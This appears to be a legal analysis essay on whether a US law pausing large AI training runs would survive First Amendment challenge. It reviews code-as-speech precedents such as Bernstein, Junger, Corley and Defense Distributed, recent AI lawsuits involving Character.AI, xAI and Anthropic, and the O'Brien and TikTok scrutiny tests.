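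Courts seldom interfere with safety approval systems, even when the challenger has a very strong reason for wanting an exception. In *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007), a federal appeals court held that terminally ill patients had no constitutional right to buy drugs that had passed only the first stage of human trials. A developer seeking to train a larger AI model would have a less sympathetic case.

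Nuclear reactor licensing is the closest comparison for a pause, because the license comes before construction. Drug law is a looser fit, because a chemist can generally make a new molecule without the drug regulator's approval. A company needs approval only to test the molecule on people or sell it, so drug law is a better precedent for controlling the release of models than for controlling their training.

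The larger problem is that none of these products generates speech. Even in drug law, judges treat speech about a drug differently from the drug itself. In 2012, an appeals court threw out the conviction of Alfred Caronia, a sales representative prosecuted over his promotion of a drug for unapproved uses, because it rested on his speech. The court could separate the drug from the sales pitch, but that separation is harder with a language model, because the same weights may both write an essay and attack a server.

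Salib answers with *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Court let a city restrict where adult cinemas could open because the city was concerned about crime nearby, not the ideas in the films. On this view, Congress could likewise act against harms that models cause. But the Court reviewed the cinema rule more strictly than ordinary business regulation, asking whether it served a substantial interest and left other outlets open, so a pause defended this way would face at least intermediate scrutiny.

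### The printing press

One objection to calling training "only conduct" is that operating a printing press is conduct too. Volokh and colleagues argue that the First Amendment protects technologies for speaking, and that "the press" is the name of one. A speaker on a FIRE podcast said that freedom of the press means that Benjamin Franklin is free to operate the machine. Volokh and colleagues also cite rulings that protect people who film the police. People who film can later show the recording to others, so the protection begins before anyone communicates. A developer would argue that the same protection covers a training run.

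Campbell writes that buying a press or a computer expresses nothing, but that a ban on buying them would raise obvious First Amendment concerns. Atkinson and colleagues list technologies to which people have compared AI, including fire, electricity, the steam engine and the printing press, and say that none of them has First Amendment protection. By including the printing press, they unintentionally help the developer, because Campbell's concern applies to it.

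Judges have already applied the conduct label too broadly. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Texas's law on social-media moderation partly on the ground that it regulated conduct. Judge Andrew Oldham suggested that the platforms were reviving *Lochner* in First Amendment form, according to *First Amendment Inversion*, a *Texas Law Review* article. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court vacated that judgment and treated curating feeds as expression.

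The government's best response is to distinguish harms by how they happen. *Laws of General Applicability*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, illustrates this with the Espionage Act, which made it a crime to obstruct military recruiting. The government could apply that law to someone who burned down a recruiting office, but courts today would overturn a conviction for handing out antiwar leaflets, because leaflets obstruct recruiting only by persuading their readers.

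By that standard, a pause is easiest to defend as a way to prevent models from breaking into computer systems, since the damage doesn't depend on anyone reading the output. It is harder to defend as a way to prevent models from giving bioweapon instructions, because a person has to read them and act. Preventing propaganda is a weaker justification still, and Salib himself expects rules on false and bigoted outputs to face more difficulty than rules on deadly ones. If Congress wanted to rely on the conduct argument, it would be safer not to let the agency refuse a license because of propaganda or offensive opinions.

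## What US courts have decided about computer code

American judges have been deciding for thirty years whether computer programs are speech or conduct. Programs are hard to classify because they are both texts and working parts of a machine. A programmer writes source code, which other programmers can read, and another program translates it into object code, the instructions a chip carries out. When the government restricts a program, the author typically objects that this is censorship of a text, and the government responds that it is regulating a tool. The leading cases concern encryption, DVDs and printable guns. In nearly all of them somebody wanted to publish a program, whereas a pause would stop people from running one.

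### Snuffle

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, developed an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish the algorithm, a mathematical paper explaining it, and the source code, and to discuss them at conferences and in classrooms, according to *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which backed his lawsuit. Federal arms-export rules required him to submit his ideas for review, register as an arms dealer and apply for a license. He sent the State Department his code and papers in June 1992, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*.

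Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for Daniel Bernstein twice in 1996. In April she held that source code is speech, because she saw no meaningful difference between a programming language and German or French. She added that even object code works as a language, since it still contains the programmer's text, translated for the machine. In December she held that the export licensing rules for encryption software were an unlawful prior restraint.

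The Commerce Department was in charge of the licenses by 1999, when a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against it two to one. Krause (2026), a federal appeals judge in another circuit, reexamined that ruling in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* and pointed out that the majority relied on evidence that cryptographers used source code to state hypotheses precisely and review one another's ideas. The dissenting Ninth Circuit judge thought encryption source code was a tool for building things, even if academics sometimes shared it to show what they had built.

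The majority also objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion over licenses and that an applicant could wait indefinitely without reaching a court. Part of that objection would apply to the test statute, because it sets no deadlines.

Later accounts disagree on what the Ninth Circuit said about object code in *Bernstein*. Mark and Scher (2025) write in *Governing AI R&D* that the court rejected the idea that object code is speech. The panel did say that programmers write source code for people to understand and that object code is for machines. But Krause quotes a footnote in which the panel "express[ed] no opinion" on whether object code could be expressive, because the record contained no information about its expressive uses. Given that footnote, a government lawyer can't cite *Bernstein* for a rule that object code falls outside the First Amendment.

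A developer also cannot cite *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, the most famous American ruling that code is speech, as binding law in any court, including the federal courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion on 30 September 1999, after a majority of its active judges voted to rehear the case (Hug, 1999). The government relaxed its export rules soon afterwards and the rehearing never took place, but judges still read the opinion for its reasoning.

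### A law professor and a hacker magazine

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department let him export a printed book chapter containing code but required a license for the same code in electronic form. A trial judge ruled for the government, reasoning that encryption source code is essentially a device. The Sixth Circuit reversed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000).

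In *Junger v. Daley*, the Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score. Most people can't read a score, but musicians use it to communicate, and programmers use source code in the same way. The court therefore protected source code in general, whereas the Ninth Circuit panel had relied on evidence from one field. It said that judges should consider what a program does only when they decide whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it, and that intermediate scrutiny applies at that stage. *Junger* still binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. It is the ruling that helps developers most, but it did not strike down a law, because the judges sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional.

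*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) went further on object code, though the publisher lost. Eric Corley's magazine *2600* had posted the source code and object code of DeCSS, a program that removes the encryption from DVDs. Film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids supplying tools for breaking copy protection. The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held that both kinds of code can be speech when one programmer passes them to another, because a trained reader can learn something from either.

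The court nevertheless upheld the ban under intermediate scrutiny. It reasoned that the law applied to DeCSS only because the program could make a computer decrypt a disc, and that this capability wasn't speech. The judges compared DeCSS to a skeleton key, which a state can ban from sale even though someone might learn about locks by examining it.

*Corley* built on *Vartuli* (2000), a case about software that told currency traders when to buy and sell. Under these two rulings, a programmer's communication with the computer itself is "never protected". Communication with an ordinary user may be protected, but a program's function doesn't become speech merely because a user starts the program. Of the points in these cases, the one about computers would most help a government defending a pause, because engineers who start a training run are sending instructions to chips.

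### Files that print guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making firearms with a 3D printer, including the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. The federal government first tried to stop it with the arms-export rules that Bernstein had faced. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit declined to suspend those rules while the company's lawsuit continued, without deciding whether the files were speech. The government settled in 2018.

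New Jersey's attorney general then sent the company a cease-and-desist letter, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), an article on a University of Richmond law journal's site. The legislature also made it a crime to give unlicensed people in the state digital files that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun. The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued.

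On 12 February 2026 a unanimous panel of the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled for the state. Krause wrote that the First Amendment can cover code, but that judges can't assume it does, because all code is functional. Code with no expressive purpose, use or intent is not covered. She rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music because a score has no purely functional use. She also borrowed two examples from the legal scholar Orin Kerr of acts that convey ideas but are not constitutional rights: robbing a bank to teach bank robbery, and kicking someone in the shins to communicate the concept of a kick in the shins.

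Under her test, a court looks at five things:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how people use it;
- who is communicating through it, and with whom;
- what purpose it serves;
- what it communicates, if anything.

The company lost because its complaint gave the court too few facts to apply the test. The complaint listed file formats and asserted that every file had technical, artistic and political value, but it didn't explain which files the law covered or what anyone would learn from them. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add such facts, and it refused.

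The Third Circuit therefore did not hold that files for printing guns are unprotected. The title of Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) overstates the ruling. Everytown, a gun-control group, had filed a brief supporting New Jersey. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) more accurately concludes that technology companies now have a better chance of protecting their code if judges find it expressive.

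The company has asked the Supreme Court to take the case. According to the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, the Court requested a response on 24 September, and the state filed one on 25 November. The justices had not announced a decision by the start of December. Such a request usually means that at least one justice is interested, though the Court turns down most petitions even then. The company also asks the justices to resolve a disagreement between two appeals courts over whether the lawsuit belongs in Texas or New Jersey, so they could take the case without ruling on code.

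### Where the courts agree and disagree

All these courts protect code as a way of communicating with people, and all let the government regulate what code makes a machine do. They disagree about when a judge should consider that function. In Ohio, a judge would treat published source code as speech and then ask whether a law aimed at its function passes intermediate scrutiny. In New Jersey, the author must first show that the restricted use of the code is expressive; otherwise, the law gets only rational-basis review.

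The company's lawyers, Blackman and Flores, argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that the Third Circuit has broken with a consensus among the appeals courts. Besides *Junger* and *Corley*, they cite *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2022), in which the D.C. Circuit wrote that the other appeals courts that had addressed the issue agreed that code is speech. They also report that a federal district court in Florida adopted Krause's test within two weeks and denied temporary relief for lack of facts.

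The consensus is weaker than it appears. In *Green*, the government had conceded that the First Amendment covered the code, so the D.C. Circuit did not need to decide whether it did. *Corley* excluded a programmer's communication with the computer at the outset, much as Krause would. There is real disagreement about published source code, but none of these decisions protects the mere act of running a program.

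### The paper and the training code

A paper describing a training method is the easiest thing for a court to categorize as speech, because it is written for people to read. A law against publishing it would be a prior restraint of the most suspect kind. Mark and Scher consider a proposal to classify AI research the way the government classifies nuclear-weapons research, and they conclude that the government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They think company research may get weaker protection than university research, but would probably still get some.

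The closest precedent is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case within months, after similar information appeared elsewhere, and no appeals court ruled on the merits. The test statute does not restrict publication. A researcher could publish complete instructions for a run of 10^27 operations and would break the law only by carrying them out without a license.

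Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training code, because people write, analyze and refine it, and because graduate courses teach much the same techniques. Most of it is in Python, which a trained reader can follow fairly easily. A professor who posted training code for students would be in nearly the same position as Junger, and would probably also pass Krause's test.

A company might have more trouble. Many developers keep their training code secret, and a company that shows its code to no outsiders has a harder time explaining whom it wants to inform. It could answer, truthfully, that its engineers communicate with one another through the code every day, but a court might ask how a pause interferes with that communication. Under the test statute, the engineers could still write and discuss code for enormous models, and they could run the same program with smaller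 settings as long as the total stayed at or below 10^26 operations.

### The weights

Weights are much harder to classify. Mark and Scher say they resemble object code because they instruct a machine and don't carry ideas between people. Cryptographers could discuss Snuffle line by line, but people don't discuss trillions of parameters one at a time. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights. The retitled version of their paper, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, is less firm. Its abstract says the amendment "may provide some degree of protection" for algorithms or outputs, but that such protection wouldn't rule out regulation. It makes no claim about weights.

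Comparing model weights to object code is a reasonable start, but it doesn't show that weights fall outside the First Amendment. The Ninth Circuit left the status of object code open, and *Corley* protected object code that passed between programmers. Even if a judge treated weights exactly like object code, the developer could still win on whether the First Amendment covers them.

Weights also differ from object code in ways that favor each side. Object code is translated from something a programmer wrote, which is why Patel could call it a language. Weights are not translated from any program, so their claim to protection is weaker. But a language model's weights produce prose, while DeCSS could only unlock discs. Mark and Scher accept that a language model's function is itself expressive, and say critics might therefore find its function and expression impossible to separate.

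Under Krause's test, the answer would depend on what a developer does with the weights. If the developer posts them for anyone to download, other researchers can study and alter them, and a judge might treat the release as communication between programmers, as in *Corley*. If the company only loads the weights onto its own servers, their immediate recipient is a chip. The developer would then have to rely on the people who read the model's answers as its audience, and the case would depend on the older dispute about whether those answers are anybody's speech.

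Krause also compares code to navigational charts. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom guide liable to readers who had eaten poisonous mushrooms. The court reasoned that an aeronautical chart is a technical tool, more like a compass, while a book is thought and expression. A model that steers a drone is like the chart, while one that writes an essay, which the reader may accept or dispute, is more like the mushroom book. Since the same weights can often do both, the comparison gives a judge no clear answer for a general-purpose model.

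These arguments would matter most in a challenge to a ban on releasing weights. The export controls on AI models are one example, and they resemble the encryption rules more closely than a pause does. The Sanders-Casar bill's ban on deployment might also apply to a developer who posted weights online, and the gun-file cases would be the obvious precedents if it did. The test statute stops developers from producing new weights but does not restrict the publication of existing ones.

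### Running a program and publishing it

New Jersey's gun law shows why that difference matters. One clause makes it a crime to distribute the files to unlicensed people, and another makes it a crime for an unlicensed person to print a gun. The challengers argued that the distribution clause was censorship. They challenged the printing clause under the right to bear arms, and that claim failed because nobody in the case claimed to have tried to print a gun and been stopped. Krause's opinion mentions no argument that operating the printer was itself speech. The test statute's ban on unlicensed training is much closer to the printing clause.

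The older cases also concerned distribution. The encryption rules restricted exporting a program, which included posting it online, but left Bernstein free to encrypt messages on his own computer in California. The copyright statute in *Corley* separately bans breaking copy protection and supplying tools to break it, and Corley was sued for supplying them. Unlike a ban on running a program, which leaves the text available to everyone, a ban on publishing it deprives readers of whatever they could learn from it, even if none of them would ever run it.

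A developer would reply that some programs reach an audience only when a machine runs them. The Supreme Court protected video games in 2011, and a state could hardly avoid that ruling by letting people read a game's code but forbidding them to play it. Krause herself wrote that playing music is always expressive. But a player sees and hears a game while it runs, whereas a training run consists of weeks of arithmetic on chips, with no audience.

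Researchers could add that a training run is an experiment, and that they can't publish results they aren't allowed to obtain. The Ninth Circuit panel did mention empirical testing when it listed the ways cryptographers used source code. But it was protecting the written code in which researchers express and check their ideas, and the case didn't involve a ban on experiments. Kerr's bank robbery example is a problem for this argument too, because an act doesn't become speech merely by teaching somebody something, just as a chemist who learns from an explosion still needs a permit for the explosives.

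The developer's best argument under Krause's test is that the purpose of the run is to make a system that writes. This is the same as the ink argument from *Minneapolis Star*, and the code cases add little to it. If a judge accepted it, *Junger* and *Corley* would suggest intermediate scrutiny for a law aimed at what a program does.

Where the developer sued would also matter, though less than the disagreement among the appeals courts suggests. xAI trains models in Memphis, Tennessee, where *Junger* is binding, and might be able to sue there. But *Junger* protects source code as a means of communication, and the test statute would not restrict source code. The company would do better to supply the kind of facts that Defense Distributed left out, such as who studies its weights and what its staff mean to express when they choose the data. In a court that follows Krause, a developer without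 such facts could lose its speech claim before either side presented evidence about how dangerous the model would be.

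## What US courts have said about AI models so far

American judges have started to rule in cases about AI models themselves, but none of the five main disputes involves a law against making one. The disputes concern a chatbot's conversations with a teenager, a duty to publish facts about training data, a state law on algorithmic discrimination, a ban on tools that digitally undress people in photographs, and the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. Two other suits, one against the Commerce Department's June 2026 order and one by nonprofits that want to freeze development, are mostly about who has the authority to order a halt.

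### A chatbot's words

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies. The company asked the court to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal district court in Orlando, let most of the claims go ahead. She was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech.

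The company had compared its chatbots to video games and other media that courts already protect. Conway thought the comparison was incomplete because the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together are expression. She drew on Justice Barrett's doubts in *Moody* about whether the First Amendment protects choices that a company leaves to an AI system. But she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech, which the Supreme Court had recognized in *Lamont v. Postmaster General*. She also let Garcia sue over the app as a defective product, as long as the claims concerned its design and not the ideas in the conversations.

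Conway left open whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. The company could have tried again with evidence about how its system works and what users get from it, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court is likely to review her reasoning. Her opinion doesn't bind other judges. It is useful to a government mainly because she expected the developer to explain what made the output expressive, much as Krause later expected for gun files. A developer challenging a pause would face the same demand.

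### Facts about training data

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to post a summary of their training data, including where it came from, roughly how much there is, and whether it contains copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic data. xAI sued, arguing that the state was forcing it to speak. A notice on a company's website is plainly speech, so this argument avoids Conway's question of whether a chatbot's output is speech.

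*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three ways a court can review a disclosure requirement. Strict scrutiny is the default. If the disclosure counts as commercial speech, roughly speech connected to a sale, a court may apply the *Central Hudson* test, a version of intermediate scrutiny. The most lenient test, from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about an Ohio lawyer's advertisement, lets a state require purely factual and uncontroversial statements that reasonably relate to a substantial interest, unless the burden is undue.

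On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal, a federal district judge in California, refused xAI's request to suspend AB 2013, the state's law on disclosing AI training data. He thought the law probably regulated commercial speech, since facts about training data help customers compare models. xAI argued that the legislature really aimed to root out bias, but its evidence came from a supporter's testimony, and nothing in the statute requires a developer to discuss bias. Bernal doubted that *Zauderer* applied, because the Supreme Court has used it mainly for misleading advertisements, so he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test. He found it too early to say whether California had required more disclosure than it needed, and he warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" as the case developed.

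xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal on 18 November, and the court had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* California's defense, as described in Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, is that transparency for the public is an important governmental interest.

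Bernal did not have to consider whether a state may limit training, and xAI's case doesn't depend on training being speech. Oddly, a requirement to publish a paragraph about a model could therefore face stricter review than a ban on building it.

A win for xAI might even help a government defend a pause against the argument that legislators should have tried disclosure first. If the Ninth Circuit made disclosure laws hard to defend, the government could reply that disclosure wasn't a legally available alternative. That reply would work only if the ruling were broad, because a decision that AB 2013 requires slightly too much detail would leave rules on safety reports and audits mostly unaffected.

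The appeal could also affect how an agency runs a licensing system. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe an earlier case in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report the risks they posed to children and how they would reduce them. The judges applied strict scrutiny because the law required companies to give opinions about harmful content. An agency handling applications under the test statute would want a similar report from each developer on what could go wrong and what the developer would do about it. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. For the test statute, that would mean asking developers for test results and security measures and letting the agency judge the danger.

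### Colorado and the values in a model

xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law that comes closer to what happens inside a training run. The state's SB 24-205 requires developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, for example in decisions about who gets a job or a loan. According to R Street Institute's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China*, xAI argues that the law pressures developers to change their training, prompts, outputs and disclosures until their systems reflect the state's moral views. The article supports the suit, and it presents the legal theory without the state's answer.

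No court appears to have ruled on this theory. Colorado's legislature had already postponed the law's start date to the end of June 2026, and legislators can end a suit like this one by rewriting the law before a judge rules.

The theory resembles Özden's argument that writing values into a model is expression. If a court accepted the theory, a developer could cite the ruling against an agency that refused a license until the developer changed how its model talks about race or politics. The ruling would help much less against the test statute's compute threshold, which a developer can satisfy without changing the model's values. Colorado could also answer that it regulates discriminatory decisions, which even Barthold accepts a state may do.

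### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

In May 2026 Minnesota banned what it calls nudification technology. The law bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images that show an intimate body part of an identifiable person that the original photo did not show. The state can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows someone to access, download or use such a tool. The Senate passed the bill unanimously, and all but one House member supported it. The state said it was responding to a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material from products like xAI's image tool, Grok Imagine.

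xAI filed *xAI v. Ellison* on 27 July, days before the law took effect on 1 August. It called the statute an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech", and said that liability without fault would force it to restrict image editing in general. Some of its criticism has support from people who dislike the company. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) points out that the law isn't limited to images made without consent, so it might cover someone who edits a photo of themselves. The article adds that Minnesota's own Supreme Court had already shown legislators, in a case on the sharing of private sexual images, how to write a law that survives strict scrutiny.

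On 31 July, Judge Donovan Frank of the federal district court in Minnesota refused to block the state's ban on image "nudification" because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it. On 4 September he also denied a preliminary injunction, again relying mainly on the delay and finding that xAI had not shown irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes him as finding "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored the state. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its First Amendment claim.

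xAI appealed the same day, and on 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, put the law on hold while it considers the appeal, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Appeals courts weigh a challenger's chance of success before they issue an order like that, so the judges probably found xAI's argument at least plausible. Nobody can tell which part of it they liked, and no judge has yet explained whether the law is constitutional.

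### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The longest opinions in these disputes come from Anthropic's two lawsuits, which have little to do with training. In late 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

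Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes with different routes for judicial review. In both suits, it claimed that officials had retaliated against it for public advocacy by the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The retaliation claim didn't depend on whether Claude's answers or weights are speech.

Judge Rita Lin (2026), of the federal district court for the Northern District of California, suspended the measures on 26 March but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic without a trial. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the punishment. Hegseth had complained of Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the Pentagon's official memorandum cited the company's "increasingly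 hostile manner through the press". For two years, military customers had accepted limits on Claude's use and praised the product. The record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk from before the argument became public.

The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one against Anthropic on 25 September in a case about much the same events. Judge Gregory Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the designation hurt the company, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). But he saw no causal link between the advocacy and the designation. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had still included it in a $200 million contract in 2025. Officials made the designation only when Anthropic refused a contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute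 did not authorize the designation, so she did not reach the First Amendment question.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample for predicting what the court will do here.

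Neither court decided whether a company's choices about its model are speech. Lin expressly left open Anthropic's claims of content and viewpoint discrimination. She also left open whether a company's decisions about how others may use its technology are protected in their own right (Guariglia, 2026, *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, EFF). Özden's proposed argument from *303 Creative* therefore remains untested.

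The rulings matter more for how officials would run a licensing system than for whether Congress could create one. If the agency under the test statute refused a license to a developer who had criticized the administration, the developer would search officials' messages and posts for evidence of motive. The result might depend on whether the judges read that evidence as Lin did or as Katsas did. A general threshold passed by Congress would be much harder to attack as retaliation against one company.

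Lin also held that the government had violated due process by acting without giving Anthropic notice or a chance to respond. The Pentagon gave four pages of reasons, mainly that Anthropic could switch Claude off or alter it during military operations. Anthropic's technical staff explained under oath that the company can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered no contrary evidence. The case shows a developer defeating a claim of danger by explaining how its technology works, but it concerned a public label and lost contracts, so it doesn't settle what process an applicant for a training license is due. An agency would make fewer mistakes like the Pentagon's if it shared its evidence with applicants before refusing them.

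An earlier order helps the government. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation. It described Anthropic's possible losses as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and weighed them against interference with military purchasing during a war. A developer asking a court to suspend a training pause would also claim financial losses, perhaps large ones, but the government might not have a war to cite.

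### The appeal that could matter most

Of the appeals still pending in these five disputes, developers could learn the most about a pause from *xAI v. Ellison*. The other laws and orders concern what a company publishes, how its system treats people, or how the government chooses suppliers. Minnesota's law comes closest to forbidding a model, because it bans companies from offering software that can alter photos in a certain way. The ACLU of Minnesota, which supported an early version of the bill and later opposed it, argues that "creating the technology" to do this is itself protected. A developer would have to make a similar argument about training.

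An Eighth Circuit ruling for Minnesota would probably help a government defending a pause more than a ruling for xAI would help developers. If the court held that a state may regulate such a tool as a product, because a law against a software function isn't a law against speech, the government would rely heavily on the opinion. The *Corley* ruling on DVD software already gives that reasoning some support. Minnesota's law applies only to images with particular content, so the court could subject it to strict scrutiny without deciding how to treat a rule based on the number of operations used in training.

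The court might also decide the case on narrower grounds. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, expects the appeal to clarify some of the limits on AI regulation. The law's strict liability raises the question of what a company must know before a state can punish it. xAI could cite *Smith v. California*, the bookseller case, and argue that it can't inspect every image its users make.

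A ruling on that point would hardly affect the test statute, since engineers know before they start a training run roughly how many operations it will take. The Sanders-Casar bill's ban on "precursor" traits is more vulnerable, because a developer may not learn that a model has one until training is finished.

The Ninth Circuit's decision on AB 2013 would bind the federal courts in California, so it would have more immediate authority over the largest developers. It would probably settle more about safety reports than about training. If the Ninth Circuit protected only a company's own statements about its data, a developer challenging a pause there would still need to persuade a judge that the training computation itself is speech.

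## Whether a pause could be lawful even if training counts as speech

Even if a court ruled that training is speech, a government could still defend a pause by showing that the law targets danger rather than ideas and gives developers a fair way to get permission.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for them either way. Mark and Scher advise policymakers to assume a high level of protection. They expect licensing to survive with proper safeguards, but warn that an outright moratorium comes close to the kind of censorship that courts almost never allow. Salib thinks a model's output is nobody's protected speech, but accepts that a weaker form of First Amendment review applies to laws on tools that help people speak or listen,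 such as loudspeakers.

### Laws that restrict speech incidentally

The usual test for a law aimed at something other than speech comes from David O'Brien's burned draft card. Chief Justice Earl Warren assumed for the sake of argument that burning the card was expression, and he upheld the conviction anyway. In its summary of the ruling, the Supreme Court lists four conditions that such a law must meet:

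1. it falls within the government's constitutional power;
2. it furthers an important or substantial interest;
3. that interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression;
4. it restricts expression no more than the interest requires.

According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. O'Brien*, Chief Justice Warren found that the law applied only to the "noncommunicative aspect" of what O'Brien did. Draft cards proved that men had registered and helped draft boards stay in touch with them.

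Training fits that reasoning fairly well if the danger is that a model will break into computers, because that danger doesn't depend on what the developer hoped to express. The last condition is also easier to meet than it sounds. In *Ward*, a case about concert volume in Central Park, the Court explained that the government need not choose the least restrictive method. The rule must help achieve the government's aim without being substantially broader than necessary.

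O'Brien also argued that Congress's real aim was to silence protesters, and he could quote members who had said so. Warren refused to treat its supporters' motives as grounds for striking down the law. Developers challenging a pause would also have plenty of quotations to use. When Sanders announced his superintelligence bill, he said humanity's future could not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Courts treat a neutral-looking law as content-based if legislators passed it because they disagreed with a message, but resenting an industry's power is a different motive and probably wouldn't be enough.

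### The TikTok ruling

In 2024 Congress made it unlawful to distribute or maintain TikTok in the United States unless the app was no longer controlled by its Chinese parent company, ByteDance. The government didn't dispute that a sale was commercially infeasible in the 270 days allowed, so the law amounted to a ban on a service with 170 million American users. TikTok sued, and an appeals court upheld the law after assuming that strict scrutiny applied. The Supreme Court also upheld the law, without dissent, in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), a week after hearing argument.

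The justices doubted that the law directly regulated speech, since it concerned who controlled a company. They also admitted that the Court had never set out a clear way to decide when the First Amendment applies to a rule on nonexpressive activity that falls mostly on speakers. A developer would rely on that exception, which comes from *Arcara*, the bookstore case. The justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, though Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought precedent had already settled that it did. A court reviewing a pause could make the same assumption and consider only whether the government's reasons were good enough, without deciding whether training is speech.

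The justices applied intermediate scrutiny to the TikTok law because it did not depend on content. TikTok could not escape the law by changing what its users saw, and the government's main reason, keeping Americans' personal data from China, had nothing to do with the videos. The law named one company, which usually makes judges suspicious, but the justices thought TikTok's size and its exposure to Chinese control justified the special treatment. By that reasoning, the test statute's threshold is content-neutral. A developer planning 2 × 10^26 operations can't avoid the license by changing its training data or its model's opinions, and the statute names no company.

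TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it collected, but argued that China had better ways to spy and was unlikely to demand the data. The justices replied that courts owe "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress", which often has to act before the evidence is complete. Congress needed only to draw a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, even if China had never used its power over ByteDance in this way.

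The justices took the phrase from *Turner Broadcasting* (1994), a dispute over whether cable companies had to carry local television stations, though an ABA Journal commentary ties this deference to the national-security setting. They also gave Congress some extra respect because of national security. The difference matters for a pause on American developers because the government might have no foreign adversary to point to.

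The justices relied on fairly ordinary public evidence, including a House committee report, a draft agreement listing what TikTok collected, and officials' accounts of Chinese law and past data gathering. They did not use the classified evidence the government had also filed. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was pleased about this, because TikTok's lawyers had no chance to answer it. Members of Congress who want to defend a pause should therefore publish their reasons, since a court might disregard a closed briefing on what a model can do.

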